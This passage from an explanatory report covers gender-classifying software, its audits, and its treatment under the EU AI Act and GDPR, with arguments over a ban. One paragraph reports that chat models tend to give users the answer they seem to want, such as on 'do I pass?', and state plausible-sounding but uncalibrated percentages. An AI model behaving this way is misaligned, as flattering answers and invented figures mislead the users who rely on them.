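These audits also scored the models' labels against a recorded gender. A user who asks how strangers would see her needs a different test, in which viewers judge the same pictures and researchers compare the viewers' answers with the model's. A model that does well on the first test may not do well on the second, especially for transgender users. In a similar result for voices, Doukhan and colleagues found that the classifier that was best at telling women from men was not the one that best matched listeners'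 judgments.

Chat models have one clear advantage over the older classifiers because users can correct them in ordinary conversation. A user can write "I'm a woman", or whatever wording suits her, at any point and with no five-second limit, and the model will normally use those words for her from then on.

That same flexibility makes the model unreliable as a source of feedback. Once she has told it that she is a woman, she can't easily find out what it would have answered otherwise. Chat models also tend to give the answer a user seems to want, and a question such as "do I pass?" makes that answer obvious. She could reduce the problem by opening a new conversation with no stored memory of her, uploading the picture and asking only for a plain description of the person. Repeating this with several pictures would show how stable the answer is.

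She should be especially wary of numbers. If she asks the model what percentage of strangers would see a woman, she may well get an answer like "about 80 percent." That figure is only a plausible-sounding estimate unless the model's developers have calibrated such answers against real viewers. The percentages in the French voice score could at least be traced back to 57 listeners.

A chat model can still help the way a knowledgeable friend can, without measuring how the user comes across. It can suggest how to shape eyebrows, explain which features people tend to notice, and adapt its advice to someone who wants to look androgynous.

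### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "biometric categorisation", meaning software that sorts people into groups by their faces, voices, movements or other bodily data. This includes gender classifiers, but the Act's strictest rules mostly don't apply to them.

The EU AI Act bans using biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Gender is not on the list, so software that claims to identify a person's gender from their face would not be illegal under this ban, although software that claims to identify their sexual orientation would be.

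Besides prohibiting some uses, the EU AI Act classes others as "high-risk", which are legal but come with extra duties for developers and operators. These include biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes", as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Whether gender counts depends on what "protected" means. EU equality law protects people from discrimination based on sex, so one could argue that a gender classifier is high-risk.

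The European Commission interprets the phrase more narrowly. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) connect the phrase to Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That article lists especially sensitive kinds of data, such as health and ethnic origin, but not gender or age. The Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples, applies this reading to specific systems. The table combines those examples with the prohibition.

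| What the software does | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Infers a person's sexual orientation from their face | Prohibited |
| Infers customers' gender to personalise advertising | Not high-risk |
| Estimates age to keep minors off a website | Not high-risk |
| Infers the age and gender of foreigners crossing the EU border | Not high-risk |
| Does the same to assess the risk that those people pose | May be high-risk |

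In the Commission's advertising example, a system infers gender from how customers type, but the law firm Hogan Lovells reads the guidelines as treating facial features the same way. On this reading, an app like Giggle could run a classifier on European applicants without meeting the high-risk rules for biometric systems. But the guidelines are a draft, and the courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

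A gender classifier can also become high-risk because of the system it is part of. The European Commission's *AI Act* classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, so a gender label inside a hiring tool would come under the high-risk rules, even though the same label in a shop would not.

Some duties apply at every level. Article 50 of the Act requires operators to tell people when a biometric categorisation system is in use on them, with an exception for some police work. The GDPR also requires a legal basis for handling people's photographs and gives people a right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. That right could give user correction some legal force, but a company might reply that "male" accurately recorded what its software predicted.

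Transgender people may have a further argument under the GDPR. The EU's highest court has held that data can be sensitive if a sensitive fact can be inferred from it. If a classifier's label conflicts with the gender on a person's documents, the operator might conclude that the person is transgender, and perhaps that they are having medical treatment. Whether this makes the label sensitive data under Article 9(1) would depend on the case, and the Commission's examples do not cover it.

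### Dates after the 2026 changes

EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed some of its deadlines. Parliament approved the changes in June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval later that month. The dates below come from a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

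| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions, including those on biometric categorisation |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, including one on "nudifier" apps |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as biometric categorisation and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

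Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow were not ready. The delay doesn't affect most gender classifiers, since the Commission doesn't consider them high-risk. One exception is a border authority's use of gender and age to assess travellers, where the rules don't apply until December 2027.

### Whether to ban gender classifiers

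Several groups have wanted the law to go further. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in public spaces, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The ban would have covered cameras that guess the gender of people walking past a billboard. Keyes's objection to assigning people a gender they never asked for is also an argument for such a ban.

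The case for a ban is strongest in public spaces. Quaresmini and Zanotti admit that their correction mechanism requires the user to have a device in hand. A passer-by has no screen on which to object and may not notice the sign saying a camera is in use. The benefit to her is also small, usually just a different advertisement.

Supporters of a ban can also point out that voluntary withdrawal has not removed gender classifiers from the market. Customers who lost access to Microsoft's classifier could switch to Amazon's, and anyone can download a free one. Advice against misusing a classifier also does not stop customers who intend to misuse it.

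Opponents of a ban can reply that some uses benefit the people classified. A ban on all gender classifiers would stop the private use of makeup and voice scores, and it could take information away from blind people. It could also hamper audits, because researchers need gender labels to find out whether a face-analysis product fails women, and they may need software to label millions of pictures. The EU accepted this argument even for more sensitive traits. Its prohibition does not cover labelling lawfully acquired datasets, for instance to check that they represent different ethnic groups fairly.

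A ban on gender classification would also be difficult to enforce. A regulator can order a company to delete a "gender" field from its product. It is much harder to stop a general model from describing someone as a woman, and a model that refused to do so would be worse at captioning photographs or describing a film. The EU's existing prohibition depends on what a system is designed to infer, which avoids part of this problem. A ban on gender classification could use the same test, but an operator could then ask a chat model that was not designed for the task.

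A ban on software would also not stop people from judging by appearance. Roxanne Tickle got past Giggle's classifier but lost her account when Grover looked at her picture, and she got a remedy only through discrimination law. Quaresmini and Zanotti grant that a complete ban would presumably protect people who already face discrimination. Their main doubt is whether a ban is feasible while companies profit from the technology, and they offer correction as a more modest step.

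A narrower law looks easier to justify than a complete ban or the present rules. It could prohibit operators from classifying people without their consent, while still allowing audits, accessibility tools and self-testing. But a law that required only consent would have allowed Giggle's check, since applicants chose to upload a selfie because they could not join without one. The law would also need Quaresmini and Zanotti's rule that a classifier's label must never decide who gets in.
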